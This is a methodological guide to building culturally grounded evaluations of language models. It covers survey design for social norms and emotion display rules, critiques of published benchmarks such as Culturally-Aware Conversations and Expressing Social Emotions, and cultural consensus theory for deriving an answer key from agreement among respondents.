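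How much the setting matters depends on why people object. Eriksson and colleagues asked what someone who disapproved of each scene would object to. The behaviour alone explained 91% of the variation between scenes in how often people chose "vulgar", but only 40% for "inconsiderate" and 21% for "lacks sense". A survey may therefore need only one or two settings for swearing, but it needs several for loud laughter.

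As with anchoring vignettes, respondents may fill in missing details differently, so each scene should state anything that could change the rating, such as whether an act was intentional. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* describes an experiment in which Indigenous iTaukei Fijians on Yasawa Island judged accidental harm more harshly than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did. A scene in which a guest accidentally breaks a bowl should therefore state that it was an accident.

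What an authority figure says may also affect people's judgments. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* used seven vignettes about clear wrongs, such as theft, to test whether people's judgments changed with when and where the act took place and what authority figures said about it. In the meal scene, the grandmother could tell Dan not to be formal. If the ratings rise, a model's answers should reflect that her permission suspends the rule.

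### Personal views, perceived norms and behaviour

A guest may think that refusing food is silly, believe that everyone else expects it, and refuse anyway. If asked "Is it appropriate to accept at once?", this guest could say yes, based on their own opinion, or no, based on what others expect. *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014) therefore uses separate questions for what people do, what they think is right, what they think others do, and what they think others approve of (the perceived norm).

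In the invented community, the interviewer could describe a hungry guest who answers the first offer with "I have just eaten", and then ask:

| What the builder wants to know | Question |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | What did you say the last time you were in this position? |
| Personal view | Do you think the guest gave the right answer? |
| Perceived behaviour | Out of 10 adults here, how many would give this answer? |
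| Perceived norm | Out of 10 adults here, how many think it is the right answer? |

The "out of 10" wording follows a survey about latrine use in rural Indonesia, *Enabling Factors for Sustaining Open Defecation-Free Communities in Rural Indonesia*. Small numbers are probably easier than percentages for people with little schooling.

An experiment that Bicchieri and colleagues describe shows how far apart the answers can be. A proposer dividing $10 with a responder could split it equally, keep $8, or flip a coin to choose between those two divisions. Of the proposers, 44% chose the coin, but responders guessed 28% on average. Of the responders, 52% said the coin was fair, but proposers guessed 79%. People probably know their neighbours' table manners better than they know strangers' choices in a laboratory, so the gaps in a village may be smaller.

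#### What goes wrong when the questions merge

Suppose guests in the invented community customarily stay at the table until the eldest host goes to bed. Only 60 of 200 adults want guests to stay, but the average respondent guesses that 8 in 10 neighbours do. Hosts and guests therefore stay up to please each other, though most would rather sleep. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance. If researchers asked only "Is it appropriate here for a guest to leave early?", the custom could look weak or strong, depending on whether people answered for themselves or for their neighbours. Someone asking a chatbot when to leave needs to know both what people want and what they think their neighbours want, because few hosts would mind an early departure but many would feel they had to protest.

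Approval is also a poor guide to behaviour. *Behavioral contagion on social media* points out that many people think organ donation is noble, but far fewer register as donors. Behaviour doesn't always show what people prefer, either. In Ng and Cauchi's survey, 51% of urban respondents said they ate a food they liked less because it was easier or cheaper to get.

People's reports of their own behaviour can be unreliable too, so a builder might ask a few households for permission to watch meals and note what guests say. Twenty meals are too few to give precise percentages, but enough to show whether a custom that everyone describes has nearly disappeared. The builder would still have to ask hosts who stayed silent whether they were offended.

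#### Getting honest and accurate answers

Bicchieri and colleagues warn that questions about personal views and perceived norms must match. If researchers ask people whether "I have just eaten" is the right answer, but then ask whether their neighbours value modesty, they can't check people's guesses about their neighbours against what the neighbours think.

People also tend to assume that others share their views. A small prize for guessing others' views correctly, such as the pound of dried figs that Bicchieri and colleagues suggest, may make them think harder. Some experiments found that rewards made guesses more accurate, but others found little difference.

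Some people will not tell a stranger that they dislike their elders' customs. In the randomised response technique, each person secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands on tails, and answers truthfully if it lands on heads. The interviewer can't tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin or the person's opinion. If 30 of 200 people say "no" when asked whether a custom is good, the builder doubles the number and estimates that about 60 think it is not good. This estimate is less precise, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, compared with 6 if everyone had answered truthfully.

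Vignettes can also help show why people follow a custom. Bicchieri and colleagues propose stories about a father deciding when his daughter should marry, with versions that vary the neighbours' behaviour or opinions. In the meal vignette, half the respondents could read that most guests in Dan's village now accept at once, and the other half that most still wait for the third offer. If the two groups rate Dan differently, the custom probably depends on what other people do; if not, personal conviction may matter more. Ratings of an imaginary guest are only indirect evidence of how respondents would act themselves.

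*Distinguishing fast change in social norms and slow change in personal norms*, a study of cooperative decisions, reports that people's beliefs about what others do and approve of changed faster than their own convictions. Test items based on those beliefs may go out of date sooner, so a builder with little money for a follow-up survey could repeat the questions about other people first.

### How strict a norm is

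Two communities can have the same rule but care about it to very different degrees. *Modelling social norms* explains that researchers call a culture "tight" if its norms are strong and people tolerate little deviance, and "loose" if norms are more relaxed and behaviour varies more. A model should advise more firmly when a norm is stricter. If a guest who accepts an offer too early only makes the host smile, the model can mention the custom briefly, but if the family would never invite the guest again, it should put the warning first.

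A single strictness score for a whole society can mislead. Eriksson and colleagues compared societies by how much weight people gave to care and freedom relative to loyalty, authority and purity. Where people gave more weight to care and freedom, they were more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour, but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. A visitor relying on a model that had learned only that such a society is "loose" might wrongly conclude that people there don't mind noise in a library.

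Norms also varied far more from one situation to another than from one society to another. A model could therefore do well on many common scenes by applying ordinary good manners, without any information about the community. Offences listed by local people are more likely to reveal gaps in the model's knowledge of local norms, though some of these offences will also be nearly universal.

The changes over time were small as well. Between the early 2000s and 2023–2024, crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies compared in the main analysis, while arguing and flirting became less acceptable in most of them. The rating for crying rose by an average of 0.56 points on the six-point scale, the largest of any behaviour. These small changes suggest that ratings of everyday manners go out of date fairly slowly. But the people in the newer survey were 27 years old on average and at least 55%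 were students, so the survey provides little evidence about how strict older people are.

A builder can measure strictness directly by asking what should happen after someone breaks a rule. In *Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures*, people rated how appropriate it would be to do nothing, confront the person, avoid them or gossip about them. In the invented community, most people might think that a host should say nothing to a greedy guest but that gossip afterwards is fair. A visitor would then get no warning at the table, so good advice beforehand would be more valuable.

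### A worked example from eight countries

Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, combined situations and relationships in a test of conversational style. They consulted four professors who had each studied culture for more than a decade, and chose six situations in which a good reply should differ between cultures. Each situation has its own scale of style:

| Example from the test | Scale of style |
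|---|---|
| A grandparent offers a child some pie | Insistence to yielding |
| A parent recalls a career setback | Pride to shame |
| A boss criticises an employee's slides | Politeness to rudeness |
| A neighbour reports storm damage | Directness to indirectness |
| A friend asks for a favour | Gratitude to expectation |
| A husband talks about stress at work | Self-disclosure to secrecy |

They paired each of these with eight relationships: husband and wife, parent and child, grandparent and grandchild, boss and employee, co-workers, friends, neighbours, and strangers. This gave 48 conversations, each with a fixed opening line and five possible replies. OpenAI's o3 model wrote the scenes and all 240 replies in English. The researchers checked every reply and edited about 30.

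Twenty-four annotators, three each from the United States, India, China, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Mexico and Nigeria, picked the most suitable reply in each conversation. Eight were volunteers at the researchers' university and sixteen came from Prolific. The Nigerian annotators preferred insistence when offering food, whatever the relationship. The Indian annotators preferred more gratitude at work than within the family, where people took more for granted. Three people per country are too few to establish either pattern, but the Indian example shows why an evaluation should vary the relationship between speakers.

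The researchers then gave five models the country, the situation, the relationship, the opening line and the five replies, and asked them to choose the most suitable reply. Average accuracy was highest for the United States and the Netherlands, both at 64%, followed by Nigeria at 59%. Four countries were between 52% and 56%, and India was lowest at 49%. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that the models adapt best to Western norms. With 48 conversations, the gap between India and the United States is about seven correct answers.

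The annotators' task mixed personal views with perceived norms. The instructions told them to judge by "the culture you grew up in", while the paper describes their choices as depending on personal norms. An Indian annotator who likes to thank relatives, but whose family finds this odd, could reasonably have answered either way.

#### The accepted range

Havaldar and colleagues did not want a single correct answer, so they accepted a range of replies around the average:

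accepted range = μ ± 0.674σ

Here μ is the mean of the annotators' choices and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how spread out they are. If the choices follow a bell curve, this range covers the middle half of them. The researchers rounded both ends to the nearest whole number and counted any reply within the range as correct.

Suppose three annotators choose replies 2, 2 and 5. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is √[(1 + 1 + 4)/3], or about 1.41. Multiplying the standard deviation by 0.674 gives 0.95, so the range is 2.05 to 3.95, which rounds to 2 to 4. Dividing by 2 instead of 3, as statisticians often do for small samples, gives the same rounded range. A model can score with reply 3 or 4, which no annotator chose, but not with reply 5, which one annotator chose. If the annotators choose 1, 3 and 5, the range is again 2 to 4 and excludes two of their three choices.

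The formula treats disagreement as scatter around a shared average, but people may disagree because the community has two customs. If villagers insist that a guest eat and townspeople offer food only once, the average of the two, a half-hearted insistence, could suit neither group.

The range also lets a model score well by guessing. When three of the five replies count as correct, guessing scores 60% on average, about as much as the models scored. The models were not necessarily guessing, because some ranges are narrower. When all three annotators agree, only one reply counts as correct and guessing scores 20%. But the paper does not report what guessing would score for each country, which makes the results hard to compare. Accuracy could be lower for India because the models understand Indian norms less well, or because the Indian annotators agreed more often and left fewer correct replies.

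#### Adapting the test to an unstudied culture

Crossing situations with relationships is worth keeping, as is the fixed opening line, but the situations would have to change. Havaldar and colleagues looked for situations that differ most between cultures, and for an unstudied culture there may be no expert who knows which these are. Free lists can supply situations that matter locally, and interviews can show which relationships change people's manners. A mother-in-law or a religious teacher may need a separate category.

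The replies should also come from the community. If a model writes all five, they may all miss the right one. "I have just eaten" does not fit neatly on a scale from insistence to yielding, because it sounds like a refusal but invites another offer. The builder could read the opening line to 20 or 30 people in their own language, ask what they would say next, and use the most common answers, which could include silence or a gesture.

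The survey also needs more people. In the invented community, 86% of adults expect a guest to refuse the first offer, but a random group of three would still have a 36% chance of including someone who does not. With 50 people, the builder could estimate the share to within about 10 percentage points. Havaldar and colleagues' annotators took 42 minutes on average to read all 48 conversations, and listening to an interviewer would take longer. If 200 people each heard only 12 conversations instead, every conversation would still get 50 answers.

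The most useful change would be for interviewers to ask which replies would be all right and which would give offence, first in the respondent's own view and then in the view of most people in the community. Choosing the best reply does not show whether the others are acceptable, so Havaldar and colleagues had to infer this with a formula. If 45 of 50 people accept reply 2, 30 accept reply 5 and only 4 accept reply 3, the builder can record those numbers instead of assuming that an answer between two good ones is also good.

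## Surveying emotional differences

Users tell chatbots about good news, quarrels and grief. A suitable reply depends on what people in the user's community tend to feel at such moments and how much of it they show. A survey of norms can establish how a hungry guest should answer an offer of stew, but not how much pride the guest may show when the hosts ask about an exam.

### What can differ between cultures

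According to Noba's textbook chapter *Culture and Emotion*, most scholars now look for similarities and differences in each part of emotional life instead of asking whether emotions as a whole are universal or cultural.

The same event can evoke different emotions in different cultures. *CULEMO* (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) asked people in six countries how they would feel if someone joined a meeting ten minutes late. The most common answer was anger in the United States, Germany, India and Mexico, but no particular emotion in Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates.

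People in different cultures also value different feelings. Dudy, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Cultural Representations of Emotions in LLMs through Mixed Emotion Survey*, cite research finding that North Americans tend to prefer excitement and enthusiasm, while East Asians tend to prefer calm. They also cite a study in which depressed European Americans showed less emotion but depressed East Asian Americans did not. A model that treats a flat tone as the sign of depression could therefore miss the condition in some users.

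Display rules govern which feelings people may show, and to whom. A woman might tell her sister that she is proud of an exam result but hide it from an aunt whose son failed. *Is Societal Progress Muting the Expressivity of Negative Emotions?* (Yeung, Lun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12,549 people in 48 countries and regions about how often they felt and showed each of 30 emotions. In every country, people reported showing negative emotions less often than they felt them. On a scale from 1 (never) to 9 (all the time), the average gap ranged from 0.11 points in Ghana to 0.74 in Iceland.

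An earlier study had linked individualism to people's beliefs about how much emotion someone should show. Yeung and colleagues found no link between individualism and the gap between how much emotion people feel and how much they show. The gap was larger in countries with more trust, better government and higher living standards, perhaps because people there have less need to show anger or sadness to get help. A survey that asks only how much emotion people should show could therefore produce different results from one that asks how much they do show.

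Languages also name different feelings. Belay and colleagues mention that Tahitian has no direct word for sadness and that Amharic has no exact word for surprise. Translators of a questionnaire have to use a phrase or a near-synonym instead, so respondents may rate a slightly different feeling from the one the researchers intended.

### Engaging and disengaging emotions

The psychologist Shinobu Kitayama and his colleagues sort emotions by how they affect a person's relationships. Engaging emotions connect people to others. They include warm feelings, but also guilt and shame, which people feel when they fail to meet others' expectations and which push them to repair the relationship. Disengaging emotions affirm a person's independence from others. People feel pride when they reach their own goals, and anger or frustration when they don't.

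| | Engaging | Disengaging |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Closeness to others, friendly feelings | Pride, self-esteem |
| Negative | Guilt, shame | Anger, frustration |

Penn State's *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* describes how Kitayama, Mesquita and Karasawa (2006) studied these emotions in Japan and the United States. Every evening for 14 days, participants recalled the day's most emotional episode and rated how strongly they had felt 27 emotions during it. *Maternal Self-Construal, Maternal Socialization of Emotions and Child Emotion Regulation*, a study of Romanian mothers, summarises wider evidence that people report and value disengaging emotions more in cultures that stress independence, and engaging emotions more in cultures that stress ties to others.

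### How Latin Americans and European Americans answered

Much of this research compared Japan with the United States, so it could not show whether all cultures that value close ties handle emotion as the Japanese do. In *Emotionally expressive interdependence in Latin America*, Salvador, Idrovo Carlier and colleagues (2024) proposed that Latin Americans, unlike the Japanese, maintain their relationships by openly showing warm feelings. This fits the value of *simpatía*, which *Compassion in Mexico and the United States* describes as expressing positive emotions that convey warmth and affection.

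Their first study had 598 participants: 198 European Americans, 197 Mexicans and 203 Chileans. Participants imagined discussing four situations with friends and family: succeeding in an exam or assignment, doing badly in one, hearing good news about friends or family, and hearing bad news about them. For each situation, they rated how strongly they would express 12 emotions through their face or gestures, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very strongly). These were the eight emotions in the table above and four basic ones: calm, happy, unhappy and elated.

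*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed these answers before giving the survey to language models. Salvador, who led the human study, is a co-author. With all four situations combined, Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and European Americans did the reverse. Latin Americans were also more expressive overall.

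The combined figures don't show how much emotions depended on the situation. Both groups usually expressed closeness and friendly feelings more than pride and self-esteem. The reverse was true only after a personal success, when the difference was larger among European Americans. When something had gone wrong, both groups expressed anger and frustration more than guilt and shame, and this difference was also larger among European Americans. An evaluation builder who reduced these results to "Americans show disengaging emotions" might wrongly penalise a model for suggesting that an American user respond warmly to a friend's good news.

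Salvador and colleagues report that Latin Americans' warmth stood out most after something bad happened to someone else. Their second study replicated the main findings with Colombians and added participants in Japan. It had about 550 participants, according to the University of Michigan's *Emotional expression is about fostering connections, not asserting individuality* (2023). Japanese participants expressed positive emotions less than either group of Americans, but guilt and shame more. Japanese data would therefore be a poor substitute in a test for Colombia. A review by Kitayama and Salvador treats Arab, East Asian, Latin American and South Asian societies as separate cultural zones, so Colombian answers would not be a safe substitute elsewhere either.

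The type of question may also affect the result. Krys, Vignoles and colleagues concluded that Latin American societies foster independent selves, which seems to conflict with expressive interdependence. According to Science News' *Latin America defies cultural theories based on East-West comparisons*, Vignoles's team asked people explicitly about themselves, while Salvador's team had participants imagine situations. Both findings could be true if people describe themselves as independent but use emotion to stay close to others.

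The groups also differed in average age, which was 37 for the European Americans, 26 for the Mexicans and 24 for the Chileans. The researchers found no systematic effect of age, social class or the region where people grew up, but anyone repeating the survey would do better to recruit groups of similar ages.

### The same survey with six models

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Phi 4, Mistral 7B, Qwen 3 32B and a small OpenAI model that the paper calls both 4o-mini and o4-mini. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and several were small for their time, so the results may not hold for today's strongest models.

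The researchers used persona prompts to instruct each model to answer as a white American, a Mexican or a Chilean, based on the human study's recruitment criteria. The prompts for Mexico and Chile were in Spanish. Each prompt asked for a rating of one emotion in one situation, which made 48 prompts per persona. The researchers ran every prompt 190 times on each model because a trial suggested that this many answers gave a stable spread. With three personas and six models, this produced 164,160 answers.

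They then checked whether the models reproduced eight patterns in the human answers. Models missing from a row of the table showed no significant difference in either direction.

| Pattern in the human answers | Models that matched | Models that showed the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more than disengaging ones | 6 | 0 |
| European Americans expressed disengaging emotions more than engaging ones | 0 | 6 |
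| People expressed positive engaging emotions more than positive disengaging ones | 6 | 0 |
| The gap between positive engaging and disengaging emotions was larger for Latin Americans | 0 | 5 |
| People expressed negative disengaging emotions more than negative engaging ones | 5 | 1 |
| The gap between negative disengaging and engaging emotions was larger for European Americans | 2 | 1 |
| Latin Americans were more expressive overall | 2 | 3 |
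| People expressed positive emotions more than negative ones | 6 | 0 |

All six models reversed the European American pattern. This is surprising because models usually do best on American questions. In the exam example, people in both groups favoured pride and self-esteem after their own success, but Gemini and Qwen, when answering as a white American, rated closeness and friendly feelings higher.

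The perfect match for Latin Americans is weak evidence of cultural alignment, because the models rated engaging emotions higher for every persona. They would have matched the Latin American pattern without any information about Latin America. In the three rows that depend on the size of a difference between the two groups, the six models produced 18 results, of which 4 matched the human pattern, 9 reversed it and 5 showed no clear difference. An evaluation of one community therefore needs to check whether a model would give the same answer for any persona.

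Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that training models to please users may have made them favour warm emotions. They also suggest that models may confuse what European Americans find desirable in a person with what these people express. The study did not test either explanation.

The paper contains some errors. One table lists anger as engaging and guilt as disengaging, the opposite of the human study. This is probably a printing mistake, because the text has them the right way round and the researchers reproduced all the human findings with their own method. The paper also gives the range of possible alignment scores as −9 to 9, although it lists only eight comparisons. The printed totals for Phi and Qwen do not match their rows. The six scores range from 0 to 3 out of 8 when recalculated from the rows, with one point for a match and minus one for a reversal.

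#### How varied the answers were

The models' answers were also much more alike than people's. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured this with the effective number of ratings in use:

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers with rating i. If all six ratings are equally common, N is 6. If every answer is the same, N is 1. If 80% of answers are 5 and the rest are split evenly between 4 and 6, N is about 1.9, since the two rare ratings add little to N.

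The average across emotions was 4.94 for European American participants and 5.26 for both Mexican and Chilean participants. For the models, it was 2.79 with the American persona, 3.30 with the Mexican persona and 3.23 with the Chilean persona. The models' ratings also correlated more strongly with one another (0.72) than with people's ratings (0.47), so averaging several models would not restore the missing variety.

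Some of this narrowness comes from the design. The 598 participants had different ages, families and temperaments, while each model answered 190 times as someone described only by nationality and, for the American, ethnicity. A real person who was asked the same question 190 times would also give similar answers. The result is therefore better evidence against using a model to replace survey respondents than against using it to advise one user.

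#### Temperature, language and format

A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it picks its words. Raising it barely changed most models' ratings, though it might be expected to make them vary more, as people's do. The main exception was Qwen, whose answers as a white American became far more varied but whose alignment score fell by three points. The OpenAI model's score changed by one point even though it accepted only its default temperature, so a change that small may be chance.

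Language had a larger effect. When the researchers put the Mexican and Chilean prompts in English, every model's score rose by one to four points. They suggest that the models learned more about Latin Americans from English text than from Spanish. The Spanish prompt also switches between the informal and formal words for "you", which could have contributed. Another possible reason is that the original test compared Spanish ratings with English ones, and a model may use the scale differently in each language. A builder can separate these effects by running every persona in every language.

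In a third test, the models chose between two emotions instead of rating each one. When answering as a white American, five of the six still chose engaging emotions more often, from 54% of the time for DeepSeek to 69% for Qwen. Only Gemini switched to the human pattern, choosing them 45% of the time.

The researchers also asked which of two people, one European American and one Latin American, would express an emotion more strongly. Four models usually chose the Latin American, which matched the human results better than their Spanish ratings had. But these questions were in English, and three of the four had already matched the human pattern in their English ratings. Mistral and Qwen did worse with the new format. Qwen chose the Latin American only 2.4% of the time, although it had correctly rated Latin Americans as more expressive. A builder who used only one format could therefore misjudge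 a model's knowledge.

### Who labelled the emotions in other tests

In most other tests, researchers ask a model which emotion a situation would evoke and compare its answer with a label people gave. The score's meaning depends on who those people were and how the researchers chose the situations.

For the CuLEmo benchmark, Belay and colleagues collected 400 situations from their own ideas, web searches, language models and representatives of each language. At least five people from each of the six countries labelled every situation. Most came from Mechanical Turk, but the site had too few Amharic speakers, so the researchers recruited people locally in Ethiopia. Researchers studying a community without an online panel can also recruit locally.

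The majority label often differed between countries. Germany and India had the same label for only 29% of the questions, and even the most similar pairs matched on just 55%. GPT-4 tended to give the same answer for every country. When told which country the person lived in, it predicted that people in all six would feel angry if their parents arranged a marriage for them without asking, although anger was the majority label only in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. No model exceeded 41% accuracy for India, while the best result for Mexico was 65%. These models date from 2024 or earlier.

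CuLEmo has only six labels: joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and neutral, so annotators had to record shame as guilt. This may not matter for sorting positive from negative emotions, but it matters for advice. Someone who feels guilty may need to apologise, while someone who feels ashamed may want nobody to mention the matter again.

Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Tears or Cheers?*, looked for scenes that evoke different emotions in different cultures, using 14 emotion labels. Their example is white lanterns, which suggest mourning in East Asia but can look peaceful or festive to others. For each of seven languages, at least five native speakers on Prolific labelled each scene. Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average on the text-only scenes, at about 47%.

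People labeled the scenes, but the researchers selected those scenes largely using language models' predictions. Three models first predicted the emotion in each language, and the researchers discarded scenes for which the predictions were the same in every language. This removes scenes where people differ but the models predict no difference, the failures an evaluation most needs to find. Recruiting by language also leaves participants' culture unclear, since native Spanish speakers could come from Mexico or Spain.

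In *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, Turdubaeva and Lee (2026) used emotion labels from the people who had lived through the events. The labels came from ISEAR, a 1990s project that asked students around the world to describe times when they felt joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame or guilt. Turdubaeva and Lee took 350 descriptions from each of 15 countries, all in English translation, and asked six models to name the emotion while answering as someone from each country.

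The assigned nationality made little difference, and most models were right 70% to 76% of the time. The country the event came from mattered more. Events from China and Zambia were hardest, and GPT-4o averaged about 62% on them, while events from Malawi, which borders Zambia, were among the easiest. The models often confused guilt with shame and anger with disgust. Cultural differences may explain part of the gap between countries, but so may translation or how much detail students wrote. A short account of an argument with a loved one could fit anger, sadness or guilt, so even a reader from the same town might choose wrongly.

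An older test shows what can go wrong when researchers rewrite a survey. Dudy and colleagues started from a 2010 study by Miyamoto and colleagues, in which Japanese participants were more likely than Americans to report mixed feelings after a success. They gave five models ten new situations written with ChatGPT, so the models and the people answered different questions. One situation described a person who was promoted while a colleague received a warning, and it said the person had mixed emotions, which gave away much of the answer. GPT-3.5 did best, reproducing four of the seven human patterns they checked and reversing two. The other four models each reproduced three and reversed three.

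| Test | Who supplied the labels or ratings | Whom they represent |
|---|---|---|
| Belay and colleagues | Online workers and local recruits | United States, Mexico, Germany, United Arab Emirates, Ethiopia and India |
| Dai and colleagues | Native speakers on Prolific | Speakers of Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili |
| Turdubaeva and Lee | Students describing their own experiences in the 1990s | 15 countries, including Honduras, Malawi and Zambia |
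| Dudy and colleagues | Participants in a 2010 study, who rated different situations | United States and Japan |

None of these four tests was designed to represent a community in South-East Asia, Central Asia, the Caribbean or the Pacific Islands. Sub-Saharan Africa appears only through Ethiopia, Malawi, Zambia and speakers of Swahili, and none of the tests includes the Akan. Yeung and colleagues have answers from 258 people in Ghana, which could help a builder decide what to ask. But all of them were students, and they reported how often they showed emotions, not when it was proper to do so.

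### Designing a first local survey

A first survey can keep the structure of Salvador's study but replace most of its content. The main changes are that local people supply the situations and emotion words, and that respondents answer separate questions about feeling an emotion, showing it, and what is proper.

#### Collecting situations and words

The builder can start by asking 20 to 30 people of different ages and from different places to describe four recent events: one good and one bad that happened to them, and one good and one bad that happened to someone close to them. This keeps Salvador's four types of situation but doesn't assume that everyone takes exams. An older farmer might describe a ruined harvest or a son who sent money home.

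A diary would catch ordinary events that people forget by the time of an interview. Kitayama's participants kept a diary for 14 days. People who do not write easily could leave a voice message each evening instead. Diaries take more effort, so a small team might ask only ten people to keep one.

The same people can list all the feelings a person may have around other people. For each word, the interviewer asks for a recent example, and asks who usually has the feeling and whether people would admit to it. Suppose the invented community has a word for the heaviness a guest feels when eating the food of a host who has little. The feeling is close to both guilt and gratitude but is neither. If the questionnaire offers only those two, respondents will split their answers between them, and the data will not show the local feeling. The questionnaire should use the local word, and an English explanation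 should be provided only for readers of the published test.

A survey may need only a short list of emotions. When Yeung and colleagues recalculated the gap between felt and shown emotion with 8 emotions instead of 30, the countries' results correlated with the originals at 0.97 for negative emotions and 0.85 for positive ones. The check used national averages, so it does not show that any eight words would work. The builder still has to choose the words that people mention most or find hardest to replace.

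#### Asking about feeling, showing and propriety

Salvador's participants imagined talking to "friends and family", but a person may show pride to a friend and hide it from an aunt. Each scene should therefore name the listener. Four events with two listeners each make eight scenes. For every emotion in a scene, the interviewer asks three questions, all on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very strongly):

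- How strongly would you feel this?
- How strongly would you show it to this person?
- How strongly do most people here think someone should show it to this person?

A respondent who hears two scenes with eight emotions gives 48 ratings, as many as in Salvador's study. With 200 respondents, each scene gets 50 sets of answers. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the margin of error for an average is about 1.96 × 1.5/√50, or 0.4 points. That is precise enough to detect a strong display rule but not a subtle one.

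Suppose one scene is about passing an exam that a cousin has failed. The averages might look like this:

| Emotion and listener | Felt | Shown | Proper to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pride, with a close friend | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Pride, with the cousin's mother | 5.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Guilt, with a close friend | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Guilt, with the cousin's mother | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

People in this example feel about as much pride no matter who is listening, but they hide it from the cousin's mother. They also show her more guilt than they feel. A survey that asked only about emotions shown to family would suggest that these people are not proud of success. A model that followed this result might tell a happy user to be modest, when a better reply would congratulate the user and suggest being careful around the cousin's mother.

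Asking the same person about felt and shown emotion also removes some differences in how people use the scale. If someone rates everything a point higher, the gap between the two answers stays the same. But the gap still grows if someone prefers the ends of the scale. Yeung and colleagues repeated their analysis with adjustments for response styles, and their main result for negative emotions held.

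#### Checking whether imported categories fit

The builder should not assume that pride is disengaging everywhere. They can check by asking roughly 30 people whether others usually feel closer to someone who shows each emotion, more distant, or neither. The answer may depend on what prompted the emotion. Pride in oneself could push people away, while pride in a cousin's scholarship or anger at an outsider who insulted a relative could bring a family together.

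The classification can change the conclusion. Bhattacharyya and colleagues compare engaging and disengaging emotions with a simple difference:

D = average engaging rating − average disengaging rating

Suppose people respond to a cousin's scholarship with average ratings of 4.0 for closeness, 4.2 for friendly feelings, 5.6 for pride and 3.4 for self-esteem. With the imported categories, the engaging average is 4.1 and the disengaging average is 4.5, so D is −0.4 and the community seems to favour the separate self. If local people see this kind of pride as engaging, the engaging average becomes 4.6 and the disengaging average 3.4. D is then +1.2 with the same answers, and the community seems to use emotion to bring people together.

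The main survey provides a second check on the imported categories. If two emotions belong to the same category, people who show more of one should usually show more of the other. With only 50 answers per scene, these correlations will be rough, so they can expose a category that clearly fails but cannot prove that one fits. If the categories fail, the builder can report each emotion separately, since the test requires data on when people show pride and to whom, but not the label "disengaging".

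### What self-report cannot establish

Salvador's participants predicted what they would express, and Yeung's estimated how often they had done so, so neither method recorded what people did. Someone may believe they hide anger that their family can see. A builder can ask a relative to rate the same person, but the relative may not know what that person felt. People may also follow display rules they cannot state, which is why Dzokoto and colleagues studied Akan proverbs.

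Display rules also apply in interviews. A man who would never admit shame to a stranger may not admit it to an interviewer either, so a low score for shame could mean that he rarely feels it or that he is hiding it. Letting people answer privately, on paper or by recorded message, can reduce this problem. If private answers give much higher scores than face-to-face interviews, the difference is evidence of a display rule.

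A difference between two groups may also come from age, income or how safe it is to complain, rather than culture. This matters less for a test of one community, because a suitable reply has to fit how people behave now, whatever the reason.

Finally, how people express emotion does not show how they want others to respond. A community that hides grief in public may still want a friend to name the loss, or may find that intrusive. Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn that their study is not a template for how AI should behave in the cultures they examined. To find out whether a chatbot should sound warm, restrained or proud on the user's behalf, a builder has to show people sample replies and ask which they would welcome.

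## Turning people's answers into a standard for the model

Nobody has written an answer key for an unstudied culture, so the builder has to work out a standard from people's answers and then decide how closely a model should follow it. Suppose 172 of 200 adults in the invented community say that a guest should refuse the first offer of stew. The other 28 may not know the custom, may have misheard the question, or may come from families that do things differently, and the builder can't consult a book or an outside expert to find out which.

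### Recovering an answer key from agreement

Anthropologists have the same problem when they ask questions whose answers they don't know. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed a solution called cultural consensus theory. It assumes that people who know an answer agree with one another, while people who guess give scattered answers. Tennis players, for example, would agree more about the rules of tennis than other people would. Researchers can therefore use the pattern of agreement to estimate how much each person knows, then infer the group's shared answers from those of the most knowledgeable people.

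The paper describes a study by Boster among the Aguaruna, who grow a root crop called manioc. Boster led people through gardens and asked them to name the variety of each plant. Those who agreed most with other people were also the most consistent when Boster asked them again, which suggests that their agreement came from knowledge.

#### From matching answers to competence

A person's competence, D, is the probability that they know the shared answer to a question. If they don't know it, the theory assumes that they pick one of the L options at random:

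chance of giving the shared answer = D + (1 − D)/L

Someone who knows 70% of the answers to questions with five options will guess another 6% correctly, for a total of 76%.

Without a key, the builder can't see this total but can see how often two people give the same answer. If M is the share of questions on which they match, then:

D₁ × D₂ = (L × M − 1)/(L − 1)

This removes the matches that guessing would produce. For yes-or-no questions, the right-hand side is 2M − 1, because two people who guessed every answer would match about half the time.

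Suppose Eda, Filip and Goran separately answer 40 yes-or-no questions about meals in the invented community.

| Pair | Matching answers out of 40 | Share that match | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eda and Filip | 29 | 0.725 | 0.45 |
| Eda and Goran | 29 | 0.725 | 0.45 |
| Filip and Goran | 25 | 0.625 | 0.25 |

Eda's answers match Filip's as often as they match Goran's, so the two men have equal competence. Their competences multiply to 0.25, so each is 0.5, and Eda's must be 0.9. The builder can now tell that Eda knows local manners best, without knowing any of the correct answers.

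Three people are enough to calculate competences, but not to estimate them reliably. If Filip and Goran had matched on 22 questions instead of 25, Eda's competence would be 1.42, which is impossible because competence cannot exceed 1. Larger groups provide more evidence because they contain more pairs to compare. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a statistical method called factor analysis finds the competences that best fit all of them.

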